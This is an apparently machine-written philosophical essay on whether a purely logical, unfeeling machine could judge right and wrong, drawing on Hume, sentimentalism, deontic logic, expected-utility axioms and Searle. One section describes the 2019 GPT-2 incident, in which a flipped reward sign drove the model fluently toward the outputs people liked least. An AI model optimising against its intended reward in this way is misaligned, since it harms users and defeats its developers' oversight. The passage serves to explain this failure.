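# Moral judgement in a purely logical machine, and the role of sensation and feeling

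## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A moral judgement is the mental act of taking something to be right, wrong, good or bad. Since at least the eighteenth century, philosophers have disagreed about whether a mind can do this by reasoning alone or must also feel something. This matters for machines because engineers can build machines that reason but, as far as anyone knows, have not built any that feel. A purely logical machine is a system that draws valid conclusions from the premises people give it and feels nothing. Could such a machine judge that something is wrong?

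### Verdict, judgement and motivation

Suppose a man presses a child's hand against a hot stove. Engineers give a machine every physical fact about the event, including the temperature of the metal, the depth of the burn, the signals in the child's nerves and the state of the man's brain. Then they ask it whether the man did something wrong.

Wittgenstein (1965), in *Lecture on Ethics*, the text of a talk from 1929, described a similar set-up. An omniscient person writes everything he knows in one big book, including the states of mind of everyone who ever lived. If there is a murder, the book describes it in full, along with the rage of the people who heard about it. Wittgenstein held that the book would still contain no ethical judgement and nothing that logically implied one. It could contain value judgements of the kind he called relative, which are statements of fact about how well something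 serves a purpose. A good chair is one that serves a chair's purpose, and the right road to Granchester is the one that gets you there soonest. The machine could work out many judgements like these, for instance that the stove was a good tool for burning skin. But the engineers asked about the other kind, which Wittgenstein called absolute. A man who plays tennis badly can answer criticism by saying that he doesn't care to play better, but a man who has told an outrageous lie can't excuse himself by saying that he doesn't care to behave better. Wittgenstein's claim about the book counts as much against deriving wrongness from facts about people's feelings as against deriving it from facts about nerves.

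Suppose the machine answers that the act was wrong. It may only be stating the verdict most people would give, as a visitor can report which foods the locals consider unclean without sharing the view. It may itself be judging the act wrong, whatever that involves. Or the judgement may also motivate it to act, so that it would pull the child away if it could.

In most people the verdict, the judgement and the motivation occur together, so they are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the court in a remorseful tone that he knows what he did was "wrong". He states the verdict without making the judgement, which the philosopher R. M. Hare called using the word in an "inverted commas" sense. A juror who has made up her mind but keeps quiet has made the judgement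 without stating a verdict. The "amoralist", a stock figure in the literature, sincerely judges an act wrong but isn't motivated at all by that judgement, though philosophers dispute whether such a person is possible.

Tests of machines mostly measure their verdicts. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), for example, sensibly separates language models' judgements of what is right from their predictions of what people will do and from their own decisions, but it infers all three from the models' answers to questions.

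A machine can also get its verdicts right by imitation, so researchers look beyond verdicts for what they call moral competence, which they define in different ways. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, and complain that earlier tests concentrated on predicting verdicts and neglected the reasoning. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) follows Haas and colleagues in distinguishing moral performance, or producing acceptable answers, from the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a more demanding sense that also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Including concern for others in the definition would partly settle the question in advance. This report therefore uses the term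 roughly as Haas and colleagues do, to mean producing morally appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations.

### Three machines that people call purely logical

The label covers at least three designs, and what is true of one may be false of the others.

A theorem prover starts from a list of sentences and derives what follows from them. Its list for the stove case covers physics and physiology but doesn't include the word "wrong". Someone could add the sentence that burning children is wrong. Until recently, according to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), writing a moral theory into a symbolic program was one of the few ways people expected a machine to acquire moral understanding. With the added sentence, the prover would return the usual verdict. But it would return the opposite verdict just as readily if given the opposite sentence, so we may reasonably suspect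 that whoever wrote the list did the judging.

An agent with consistent preferences also ranks outcomes, and this ranking steers what it does without any feeling attached. Consistency requires, among other things, that the ranking be transitive, so an agent that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Let A be an unharmed child, B a slightly burned child and C a badly burned one. The orders A, B, C and C, B, A are both transitive, so transitivity doesn't settle whether the agent prefers the child unharmed or badly burned. Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, attributes the general point to the eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who argued that practical reason requires an agent to choose whatever best satisfies its preferences given the odds, but cannot determine which ultimate ends it should have.

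Consistency is still worth testing for. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) makes a model choose between seven moral principles and checks whether its choices are transitive. The paper treats this structure as necessary for any evaluation of moral competence. Unlike a theorem prover, the consistent agent is disposed to act. With the order A, B, C, it will pull the child's hand off the stove without feeling anything.

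A learner trained on human judgements takes all its values from people. Delphi, an early example, learned from a collection of moral verdicts called the Norm Bank. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many people found its answers to dilemmas intuitive, but critics objected that the data represented a narrow group of people and that the model was presented as a future source of moral judgement, which went well beyond representing that data. Language models are the larger and more familiar example of such a learner.

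The trained learner fits the label "purely logical" least well. It generalises from examples, which isn't the same as drawing valid conclusions, and the verdicts it learned from came from people with feelings. The prover and the consistent agent feel nothing by definition, but learners actually exist, so the assumption that they feel nothing could be wrong.

### Sensation, affect and valence

The child's pain has several parts, and a claim that moral judgement needs "feeling" could be about any of them. Sensation is what the senses and the body deliver, such as heat, colour or, in this case, a searing in the palm with a location and an intensity. Affect covers felt states with a pleasant or unpleasant side, including emotions, moods, pleasure, suffering and the awfulness of the burn. Valence is the positive or negative side of a state, and a system can represent valence without feeling it.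 A chess program that scores a position at minus nine represents the position as bad, but nobody thinks the program feels bad about it. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A being that saw colours and felt warmth but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would have sensations without being sentient in this sense.

Ordinary pain combines sensation and affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* quotes the standard scientific definition, which begins "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience", and then describes a rare condition, pain asymbolia, in which the two seem to separate. According to the clinical reports discussed in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023), patients smile or laugh when a doctor pricks them hard enough to draw blood, and often offer another part of the body for more. In a 1988 study, Berthier and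 colleagues gave three such patients electric shocks of rising strength. The patients called the shock painful at 5.1 milliamps on average, fairly close to the 3.9 for five control subjects, but their endurance, a measure of the gap between "painful" and "intolerable", was over 600 per cent greater.

On the usual reading, these patients have the sensory part of pain without the unpleasantness. Nikola Grahek, who brought the condition to philosophers' attention, also looked at lobotomy and morphine and concluded that asymbolia was the only clear-cut case, according to a review of his book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Griffith and Kind don't think it is clear-cut. Many of the patients also had trouble understanding language. One agreed that a prick hurt but said she didn't know what the hurt really was, and that maybe it was her heart. Two others remembered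 that someone had inflicted the pain but said they hadn't felt it. With so few cases, these problems are a good reason not to rely on the patients' testimony. The distinction between sensation and unpleasantness doesn't depend on them, since one can distinguish a pain's location from its awfulness even if no patient has ever had one without the other.

Philosophers also disagree about what the unpleasantness of pain is. David Armstrong thought it was pain's power to cause an immediate desire that it stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems backwards, since people want a pain to stop because it is unpleasant. The disagreement matters for the consistent agent, which has preferences of a sort. If Armstrong is right, wanting a state to end may be closer to suffering from it than it seems.

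Psychologists who study moral judgement also sort feelings by their cause. Anger at the man by the stove is integral affect, because the thing being judged caused it. Disgust from a bitter drink the person judging is sipping is incidental affect, because the drink has nothing to do with the case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* lists sticky tables, dirty money and funny films among the incidental influences that experimenters have tried. A functional emotion is behaviour like that of someone with an emotion, driven by an internal representation of that emotion, whether or not the system feels anything.

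### The four forms of sentimentalism

Sentimentalism is the family of views that give emotions the leading role in morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) introduces it with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. A handyman in a French seaside town spends a whole day putting a skylight in a neighbour's roof, work that normally costs more than six hundred euros. The neighbour and his wife eat lunch without offering him any, and he asks for nothing. A few days later the neighbour suggests they take a scuba-diving course together, which costs about 150 euros. The handyman says he would love to but can't afford it, and the neighbour goes alone.

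Most readers feel something against the neighbour and also think that he acted wrongly. Sentimentalists believe that the feeling is in charge, but they mean different things by this:

- Explanatory sentimentalists hold that emotions explain why people make the moral judgements they make.
- Judgement sentimentalists hold that emotions make up the judgement, at least in part, or that the judgement is about emotional responses.
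- Epistemic sentimentalists hold that emotions of a suitable kind are central to justifying the judgement.
- Metaphysical sentimentalists hold that emotional responses ground the moral facts, so that the neighbour's conduct is wrong in something like the way that rotten food is disgusting.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. A psychologist might think that a flash of anger leads people to condemn the neighbour, but that the anger does nothing to justify the judgement, because whether he did wrong depends on what he owed the handyman. She accepts the explanatory claim and rejects the epistemic one. Similarly, a childhood fright may explain why someone believes that stoves are dangerous, but the belief is justified because stoves get hot.

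A different combination matters more for machines. Suppose an act's wrongness consists in the fact that it would anger an informed and impartial onlooker. Then emotions ground the moral facts, but a machine that had never been angry might still discover that the act was wrong by working out how the onlooker would respond, as a colour-blind chemist can find out that a dye is red. If instead judging an act wrong consists of being angry at it, the machine cannot make that judgement, no matter how much it knows about onlookers.

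Even the explanatory claim has a stronger and a weaker reading. Emotions might be necessary for each individual judgement or, as Kauppinen points out, only for having the capacity to judge. On the weaker reading, a person can condemn the neighbour without feeling any emotion at the time, as long as emotions are part of the capacity she is using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses "sentiment" broadly, to include desires and plans as well as emotions, so an agent with preferences but no affect arguably already has sentiments in that sense.

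### Moral rationalism and motivational internalism

Moral rationalism is the view that reason alone can discover moral principles. Plato and Kant held versions of it, and David Hume is its best-known opponent. Some rationalists think moral truths are like mathematical ones, which a being without emotions could work out and then ignore. Others, including Kant, think moral reasoning is practical, meaning that it concerns what to do, so a person who reaches the conclusion has already engaged her will. Psychologists often use "rationalism" differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their dispute is mainly about whether conscious thought or an unconscious process produces moral judgements. An unconscious process can be rational, as when people do simple sums, so a finding that people make moral judgements instantly doesn't by itself refute moral rationalism.

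Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement is thereby at least somewhat motivated to act on it, though stronger desires can override that motivation. Externalists reply that the link between judgement and motivation is reliable but contingent. Bromwich (2013) notes that they cite everyday examples of amoralism, with psychopaths and depressed people as the usual candidates.

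The theorem prover prints "wrong", but nothing in it could motivate it to act or refrain from acting. An internalist therefore has to conclude that it made no moral judgement, while an externalist can leave the matter open. The consistent agent meets the internalist's condition if a ranking that steers action counts as motivation, since the definition of internalism doesn't mention feeling.

Some internalists have loosened the link between moral judgement and motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who works for the sick and poor for twenty years, decides that she has done enough, and no longer feels motivated to continue, though she still thinks that she ought to. "Deferred" internalism counts hers as a real moral judgement because her earlier judgements did motivate her. A communal version requires only that beliefs with the same content motivate people in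 the believer's community. Read literally, the communal version might also count the judgements of a trained learner that has no motivation, provided the learner belongs to the human community whose verdicts it absorbed. It is far from obvious that the learner does belong to that community.

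## What logic alone can say about good and bad

The theorem prover derived its verdict from a premise that someone had to supply, and a better prover would need one too. In logic alone, "good" and "bad" are interchangeable labels, which can be proved in a few lines.

### Swapping the words in a proof

Logicians treat a few words, such as "not", "and", "or", "if" and "all", as logical, and every other word, such as "stove", "hedgehog" or "good", as non-logical. An argument is valid when no reinterpretation of its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. For example, "All stoves are hot, and this is a stove, so this is hot" is valid. Replacing "stove" with "hedgehog" and "hot" with "bad" throughout may turn true premises into false ones, but the argument stays valid.

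We can turn any proof of "x is good" from premises that mention neither good nor bad, such as the physical facts about the burned hand, into a proof of "x is bad" by replacing "good" with "bad" throughout. The premises stay the same because they don't contain the word "good", and each step still follows the same rule because the rules depend only on the logical words. The same substitution works with any other property, so premises that prove x is good also prove that x has every other property.

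If premises that don't mention goodness entailed that x is good, they would also entail that x is not identical to itself, because the proof would still work with "not identical to itself" in place of "good". Only contradictory premises can entail that. So consistent premises that don't mention goodness never entail that any particular thing is good.

If an argument's premises do mention good and bad, exchanging the two words throughout does not affect whether the argument is valid. "Nothing good is bad, and kindness is good, so kindness is not bad" becomes "Nothing bad is good, and kindness is bad, so kindness is not good". The general premise means the same after the exchange. Only the premise about kindness has changed, and logic alone cannot rule out either version of it.

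"Good" may not be a simple label like "hot". The philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* that "A is good" is short for "A is a good X", where the context supplies the X. Someone who overhears that Seggie is good can't follow the conversation without knowing whether Seggie is a man, a dog or a Highland stream. This seems right about the grammar, but it doesn't make the derivation work, since one can write "bad man" for "good man" just as easily.

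A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only logical form, not the meanings of words. "Tom is a bachelor" doesn't formally entail "Tom is unmarried" either, unless one adds a premise that connects the two words. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", then facts about pleasure plus that definition would entail facts about goodness. The substitution argument can't rule out such a definition, and shows only that it would have to come from outside formal logic.

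In *Morality Isn't Logical*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai pointed out that once mathematicians have verified a proof in a consistent system, they needn't worry that another proof will establish the opposite, whereas people constantly overturn one moral argument with another. For all anyone knows, a person thinking about fairness is taking a random walk from one conclusion to the next. A commenter replied that the Pythagoreans also reasoned badly about numbers, but later mathematicians made arithmetic rigorous, so someone might do the same for "fair". Dai answered that people use a different kind of reasoning to choose a rigorous definition than they use once they have it. On this view, a machine could do all the reasoning that follows from a definition and still have no way to choose the definition.

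Logic alone also cannot settle what is good or bad if moral judgements are expressions of attitude, which are neither true nor false. In his Gifford Lecture *Moral Beliefs Continued*, H. H. Price argued that approval and disapproval still have logical properties. Being against something is equivalent to being for its absence, and a person who approves of everyone who helps a neighbour, but not of William, who has just helped one, is inconsistent. If that person instead disapproved of everyone who helps a neighbour, consistency would require disapproval of William.

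Logic can at least detect a conflict. Price imagines an Englishman of the early sixteenth century who has grown up in a remote valley, sincerely approving of the burning of heretics. He goes to London, watches a burning and finds it abominable. He can't consistently keep both the principle and the reaction. Price thinks he must give up the principle, much as we must give up "all crows are black" when we find a grey one. That may well be the right choice, but he would be just as consistent if he kept the principle and decided that he had been squeamish.

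### Obligations that no theorem contains

The argument so far treated moral words as non-logical. Logicians have also tried making "ought" a logical word with rules of its own, in what they call deontic logic. It writes $Op$ for "it ought to be that $p$". The standard system, according to the textbook chapter *Deontic Logic*, takes the axioms of a basic logic of necessity called K and adds every instance of a consistency axiom:

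$$Op \to \neg O\neg p$$

If $p$ is obligatory, then not-$p$ is not obligatory. Let $p$ be an atomic sentence, one with no logical words, such as "the man lets go of the child's hand". Could the system prove, without any premises, that he ought to let go?

1. Suppose that $Op$ is a theorem.
2. A theorem remains a theorem when any other sentence replaces $p$ throughout. Replacing $p$ with $\neg p$ makes $O\neg p$ a theorem.
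3. But $Op$ and the consistency axiom together yield $\neg O\neg p$.
4. The system would then prove both $O\neg p$ and its denial. Since the system is consistent, $Op$ isn't a theorem.

The replacement in the second step needs no special rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* explains that each axiom is a pattern that covers every sentence of the right form.

The system does prove some obligations, such as $O(p \vee \neg p)$, which here means that the man ought either to let go or not. *Deontic Logic* admits that it is hard to find a sense in which a logical truth could be obligatory, and suggests reading $O$ as "follows from what some system of norms requires". On any reading, the man fulfils this obligation whatever he does, so it can't help him choose.

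The models that logicians use for this system illustrate the same point. In the simple version in Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), a model contains a set of possible worlds, with one marked as actual and some marked as "superb". $Op$ is true when $p$ is true in every superb world. A model might have two worlds, one in which the man lets go and one in which he holds on. He ought to let go if only the first is superb, and to hold on if only the second is. The physical facts are the same in both models, and the rules allow either world to be the superb one.

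The symmetry has an exception when "permitted" is a logical operator, because one can't freely exchange it with "forbidden". Russell's system makes whatever is necessary permitted but doesn't make it forbidden. But this difference comes from the rules the system's designer wrote for the two words.

### Reversing every preference

The requirements of rational action can't separate good from bad any more than the rules of proof can. The ranking of burned children showed that requiring an agent's preferences to be transitive isn't enough. The full standard theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, isn't enough either.

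The theory concerns choices between gambles. Write $L \succeq M$ when the agent likes gamble $L$ at least as much as gamble $M$, and $pL + (1-p)N$ for a gamble that leads to $L$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to $N$. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, $L \succeq M$ or $M \succeq L$ (or both, in which case the agent is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if $L \succeq M$ and $M \succeq N$, then $L \succeq N$.
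- Continuity: if $L \succeq M \succeq N$, there is some probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between $M$ and $pL + (1-p)N$.
- Independence: $L \succeq M$ exactly when $pL + (1-p)N \succeq pM + (1-p)N$, for any gamble $N$ and any $p$ above zero. Mixing the same third option into both gambles doesn't change which the agent prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if it assigned each outcome a numerical utility and chose the gamble with the highest average utility.

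Reversing every preference gives a new agent that likes $L$ at least as much as $M$ exactly when the old agent liked $M$ at least as much as $L$. The new preferences are complete, because completeness only requires that every pair have some ranking. They are transitive, because reversing every preference in a chain gives a chain in the opposite order. Continuity holds because if the old agent was indifferent between $M$ and some mixture of $L$ and $N$, so is the new one. Independence holds because mixing in a third option didn't change the old agent's preferences, so it doesn't change the reversed ones. The new agent therefore satisfies all four axioms, and its utility function is $-u$.

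Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to relief from pain, 0 to nothing happening and −1 to agony. A gamble with a 60 per cent chance of relief and a 40 per cent chance of agony then has an average utility of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 0.2$.

| Option | Original agent ($u$) | Reversed agent ($-u$) |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | 1 | −1 |
| 60% relief, 40% agony | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
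| Agony | −1 | 1 |

The original agent takes the gamble over nothing. The reversed agent turns it down, but would accept one with a 60 per cent chance of agony. Both are indifferent between nothing and an even gamble. Multiplying a utility function by any positive number, or adding a constant, changes none of an agent's choices, but multiplying it by −1 changes nearly all of them, so these are two different agents. The axioms do not determine which one has its preferences the right way round.

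The axioms don't rule out a preference for agony, but the nature of agony might. On a view close to Armstrong's account of pain, agony just is a state that whoever is in it wants to end. If this is right, no agent can have the reversed preferences about its own agony. It could still prefer somebody else's agony, as the man at the stove seems to.

### A flipped sign in 2019

Something close to this reversal once happened by accident at OpenAI, which was then training its language model GPT-2 on human preferences. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe the incident in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In one of their tasks, people read an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to give any continuation $y$ of an excerpt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$.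 Training then adjusted GPT-2 to increase

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

Here $\rho$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that the original and adjusted models give to the continuation, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the adjusted model is penalised for drifting from the original. Without the penalty, the model finds nonsense that happens to score well. When the penalty was included, 5,000 human choices were enough to train a model whose happy continuations labelers preferred to the original's 88 per cent of the time. Two labelers who saw the same four continuations agreed on the best one only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if they had picked at random.

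OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a training run in which a bug led to "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Somebody had reorganised the code and accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for straying from natural language. Together, the two changes kept the model close to natural language while pushing it towards the continuations that people would like least. Labelers had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocuous the excerpt it started from. The researchers were asleep and found out when the training run had finished.

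The algebra explains why the result was so fluent. Ziegler and colleagues give the form of the best possible model for a given reward and penalty, and one gets the flipped version by writing $-r$ for $r$:

$$\pi_{\text{intended}} \propto \rho\, e^{r/\beta} \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{flipped}} \propto \rho\, e^{-r/\beta}$$

The factor $\rho$, which contains what GPT-2 had learned about grammar and storytelling, is the same in both, and so is everything the reward model had learned about which continuations people like. The incident shows that a system can have a detailed, usable model of what people count as good and pursue the opposite with no loss of skill, though GPT-2 wasn't a von Neumann–Morgenstern agent and the incident doesn't prove anything that wasn't already clear from the axioms. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving labelers a way to halt training, like the cord that lets Toyota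 workers stop the production line. This assumes that a labeler would have seen at once that something was wrong, which nothing in the training code could do.

### Hume's gap and Prior's counterexample

David Hume had complained in 1739, in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, about a leap of just this kind from facts to values. In every system of morality he had met, the author reasons for a while in the ordinary way about God or human affairs, and then suddenly each sentence has an "ought" in it. Hume thought that "ought" "expresses some new relation or affirmation", and that writers owed their readers an explanation of how it could follow from sentences of an entirely different sort. Philosophers now use the name Hume's Law for the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion. (Hume's claim that feeling fills the gap rests on a separate argument, about what motivates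 people.)

The logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's Law in 1949 but argued against it in 1960. From "the stove is hot" one can validly infer "either the stove is hot or the man ought to apologise", since a true sentence remains true when one adds "or" and any other sentence. If this either–or sentence is a moral one, a moral conclusion has followed from a plain fact. If it isn't, then it and the factual claim "the stove is not hot" together entail that the man ought to apologise, so a moral conclusion has followed from two non-moral premises. Hume's Law seems to fail either way.

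Charles Pigden replied in 1989 that the "ought" Prior derives from "the stove is hot" is vacuous. As Russell explains Pigden's definition, an expression occurs vacuously in a conclusion if replacing it with any other expression of the same grammatical type leaves the argument valid. "The stove is hot" also entails "either the stove is hot or the man ought not to apologise", and "either the stove is hot or the man is a hedgehog". Pigden's rule is that a non-logical expression can occur non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it already appears in the premises. The rule applies to "hedgehog" as well as "ought". It also covers Prior's other inference, because the either–or premise there already contains "ought".

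This extends the substitution argument to complicated sentences, so a machine that derived "oughts" in Prior's way would learn nothing from them about what to do. Pigden accepted that his reply commits him to denying that words like "ought" and "permitted" are ever logical words, which means that deontic logic isn't logic in the strict sense. Russell thinks this notion of logic is far too restrictive for the debate about Hume's Law.

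Brown's *Two Versions of Hume's Law* points to a different way out. Prior's dilemma works only if every sentence is either moral or non-moral. In 2010 Russell and Greg Restall had proved a version of the law that puts some sentences in neither class, including Prior's either–or sentence. But their version doesn't cover such sentences. Prior's sentence is equivalent to "If the stove isn't hot, the man ought to apologise", which is what one would need to add to "the stove isn't hot" to conclude that he ought to apologise. Intuitively, a law about getting "ought" from "is" should apply to it.

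### Barriers to entailment

In a 2022 proof, Russell treats Hume's Law as one of several "barriers to entailment". Other barriers rule out deriving claims about the future from claims about the past and present, or claims about all things from claims about particular ones. Most philosophers find these much less controversial than Hume's Law, so a theorem that also covers them would strengthen the case for the law.

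She introduces the idea with a story from the philosopher David Lewis. There are two gods, one living on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest. One is angry and throws thunderbolts, and the other is generous. Each knows every truth expressible without words like "I" and "here", including how many gods there are and what they throw. Neither can deduce "I am the angry god", because that sentence is true only when the angry god says it, whereas everything they know is true whichever god says it.

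For Hume's Law, Russell varies which worlds are superb and keeps everything else fixed. A sentence counts as normative if some change of this kind can turn it from true to false. Descriptive premises never change their truth value this way, so if they are true in some situation, they stay true when the norms change. If the conclusion becomes false under such a change, the argument is invalid. Descriptive premises therefore entail a normative conclusion only if, whenever the premises are true, the conclusion stays true under every change of norms.

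The "unless" clause allows for some real exceptions. One is Prior's move from "the stove is hot" to the either-or sentence, which no change of norms can make false while the stove is hot. George Mavrodes found a more interesting one in 1964. If "ought" implies "can", then "the man can't let go" entails "it is not the case that he ought to let go". In Russell's models, if he lets go in no possible world, he lets go in no superb world, whichever worlds are superb. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall and Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, went further and called Hume's Law false, because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". Russell accepts the inference and limits the law to allow for it.

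The exceptions from Mavrodes and Vranas let a purely logical machine derive normative conclusions from facts, but only about what is impossible or unavoidable. Suppose that, given the facts, the man could either let go or hold on. We can then choose the superb worlds so that "he ought to let go" is false, or choose them differently so that "he ought to hold on" is false, so neither claim follows from the facts. Since nobody needs advice about the unavoidable, the exceptions don't seem to help the machine much.

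### Searle's promise

The philosopher John Searle tried to cross the gap by way of the meanings of words, which the substitution argument leaves open. Searle's *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964) starts from a man who utters a sentence and ends with what he ought to do:

1. Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars".
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
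3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

Grünberg lists the further premises that connect the steps. In suitable conditions, saying the words counts as promising. Every promise is an act of placing oneself under an obligation. People who place themselves under an obligation are, other things being equal, under that obligation. Other things being equal, people ought to do what they are under an obligation to do. Searle thought that none of these premises adds a value judgement, because they are all true by the meanings of "promise" and "obligation".

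The derivation doesn't contradict the substitution argument. It remains valid if "ought not" replaces "ought" throughout, though its final premise then becomes the strange claim that people ought not to do what they are under an obligation to do. The derivation therefore depends on whether the meanings of the words guarantee the usual premise. *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"* objects that they guarantee it only in the "inverted commas" sense. An anthropologist studying the Anglo-Saxons could go through all five steps without evaluating anything. For her, "Jones promised" would mean that he did what they call promising, and the conclusion would be that according to them he ought to pay. A purely logical machine could do the same, but it would be reporting a verdict, as the visitor reports which foods the locals consider unclean.

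Searle can answer that Jones, unlike an anthropologist, took part in the practice of promising and so accepted its rules. But the same steps apply to other practices. In a society with blood feuds, a man who utters the right oath places himself under an obligation to kill his enemy, so he ought to kill him, other things being equal. Most people would protest that other things are not equal here, but they can't get this from the meaning of "oath". As Grünberg notes, Searle himself granted that deciding whether other things are equal often involves evaluation. The derivation seems to show that participants in a practice can use its vocabulary to reason from facts to obligations, but it doesn't show how a machine that takes part in no practice could tell a good practice from a bad one.

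Jaggar (1974) reports that Searle's argument inspired many attempted refutations and that Searle, apparently convinced by none of them, published a revised version a few years later in his book *Speech Acts*.

### Red and green

The substitution argument doesn't show that telling good from bad takes feeling, because the same argument applies to colour words. If "x is red" followed from premises that mention no colours, then "x is green" would follow by the same proof. Logic alone therefore can't tell red from green, yet a cheap camera can sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. It uses the light that reaches it, which is a source outside logic and has nothing to do with emotion.

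So the difference between good and bad also has to come from outside logic, and feeling is only one possible source. GPT-2 got it from labelers' choices, both when the sign of its reward was right and when it was wrong. A programmer can type it in as a rule. The philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that any agent has to accept it in order to act. The comparison with colour is imperfect, because engineers know that a camera has to respond to wavelength, but people don't agree on what an instrument would have to respond to in order to detect that burning a child is wrong. Anyone who thinks the missing ingredient is feeling still has to explain why detecting goodness would require it when a camera can detect red without it.

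## The argument that values rest on feeling

David Hume thought that telling good from bad takes feeling. His main argument was that moral judgements tend to motivate people. Those who judge that a man is wronging a child, for example, usually want him to stop. The argument doesn't apply to seeing red, because people can notice that a tomato is red without wanting to do anything about it.

### Morals move people and reasoning doesn't

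Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the section that opens the third book of his *Treatise*, gave the argument in a few lines:

1. Moral judgements influence what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone never influences what people feel or do.
3. So moral judgements don't come from reason alone.

He supported the first premise from common experience. People avoid some actions because they think them unjust and do others because they think they are obliged to. If morality had no such influence, nobody would take so much trouble to teach its rules.

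Hume defended the second, more surprising premise in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, an earlier section of the same work, by going through the kinds of reasoning. One kind concerns relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. A merchant who adds up his account with a customer learns a sum, but the sum affects what he does only because he wants to settle his debts and buy goods. The other kind concerns causes and effects. Someone who learns that a stove is hot will keep her hand off it if she minds burns. If she didn't, it couldn't matter to her that stoves cause them. Reasoning can redirect a desire or aversion she already has, but it can't create one from nothing.

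Hume also argued that reasoning discovers truth and falsehood, while a passion can't be true or false because it doesn't represent anything. He thought a man's anger no more refers to something beyond itself than his thirst or his height does. This is why he notoriously said that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Many philosophers now reject the claim that passions don't represent anything, since fear of a bear, for example, presents the bear as dangerous and so can be mistaken. But the argument from causes and effects doesn't depend on that claim.

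Having argued that moral judgements don't come from reason alone, Hume used his theory of the mind to argue that they come from feeling. In this theory, everything in the mind is either an impression, such as a sensation or a passion, or an idea, which is a fainter copy of an impression. Reasoning compares ideas, so if that doesn't reveal vice and virtue, an impression must. Hume thought this impression was a particular kind of pleasure or uneasiness that people feel when they contemplate someone's character. He asked his readers to examine a wilful murder from every side. He said they would find motives, passions and thoughts, but no vice until they looked within themselves and found a feeling of disapproval.

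This last step matters most for a purely logical machine, and it seems weaker than the rest. If both premises are true, something besides reasoning has to move whoever makes a moral judgement, but it might not be something they feel. Hume wrote that some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people know them more by their effects than by any sensation, and therefore mistake them for reason. He thought that people feel these passions faintly, but his argument requires only that the passions move people to act. A consistent agent's ranking of outcomes also moves it to act.

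The amoralist, who makes moral judgements without being moved by them, threatens the first premise. If there are such people, moral judgements may influence conduct only in those who also want to do what is right. Learning that the milk is off influences what people drink because they don't want to be sick, but nobody infers that reasoning can't establish that the milk is off. An externalist could even quote Hume against himself: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." Hume meant this as a challenge to rationalists, who he thought had to show that moral truths would move every rational being.

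Kauppinen replies in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition* that there are two kinds of moral thought. Moral beliefs are ordinary beliefs and needn't motivate anyone, but moral intuitions, in which an act strikes a person as wrong, motivate by themselves. Psychopaths and other amoralists may have the beliefs without the intuitions. This would explain why the dispute between internalists and externalists persists, since each side is right about one kind of thought. It also narrows Hume's conclusion considerably, because a machine might then reach moral beliefs by reasoning alone.

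The philosopher John McDowell objected to the second premise instead. According to *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency* (2005), he regards a moral judgement as a single state that both represents a fact and motivates, which others call a "besire". If such states exist, a judgement can motivate someone and still be true or false. But this doesn't help the rationalist much, because McDowell doesn't think every reasoner can have such states.

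### Why a man takes exercise

Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), reached a similar conclusion from an imagined conversation. A man who is asked why he exercises says that he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. He might instead have answered the second question by saying that he needs his health to do his job, his job to earn money, and money to buy pleasure, but it would be absurd to ask him why he wants pleasure.

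Set out as premises, the argument runs:

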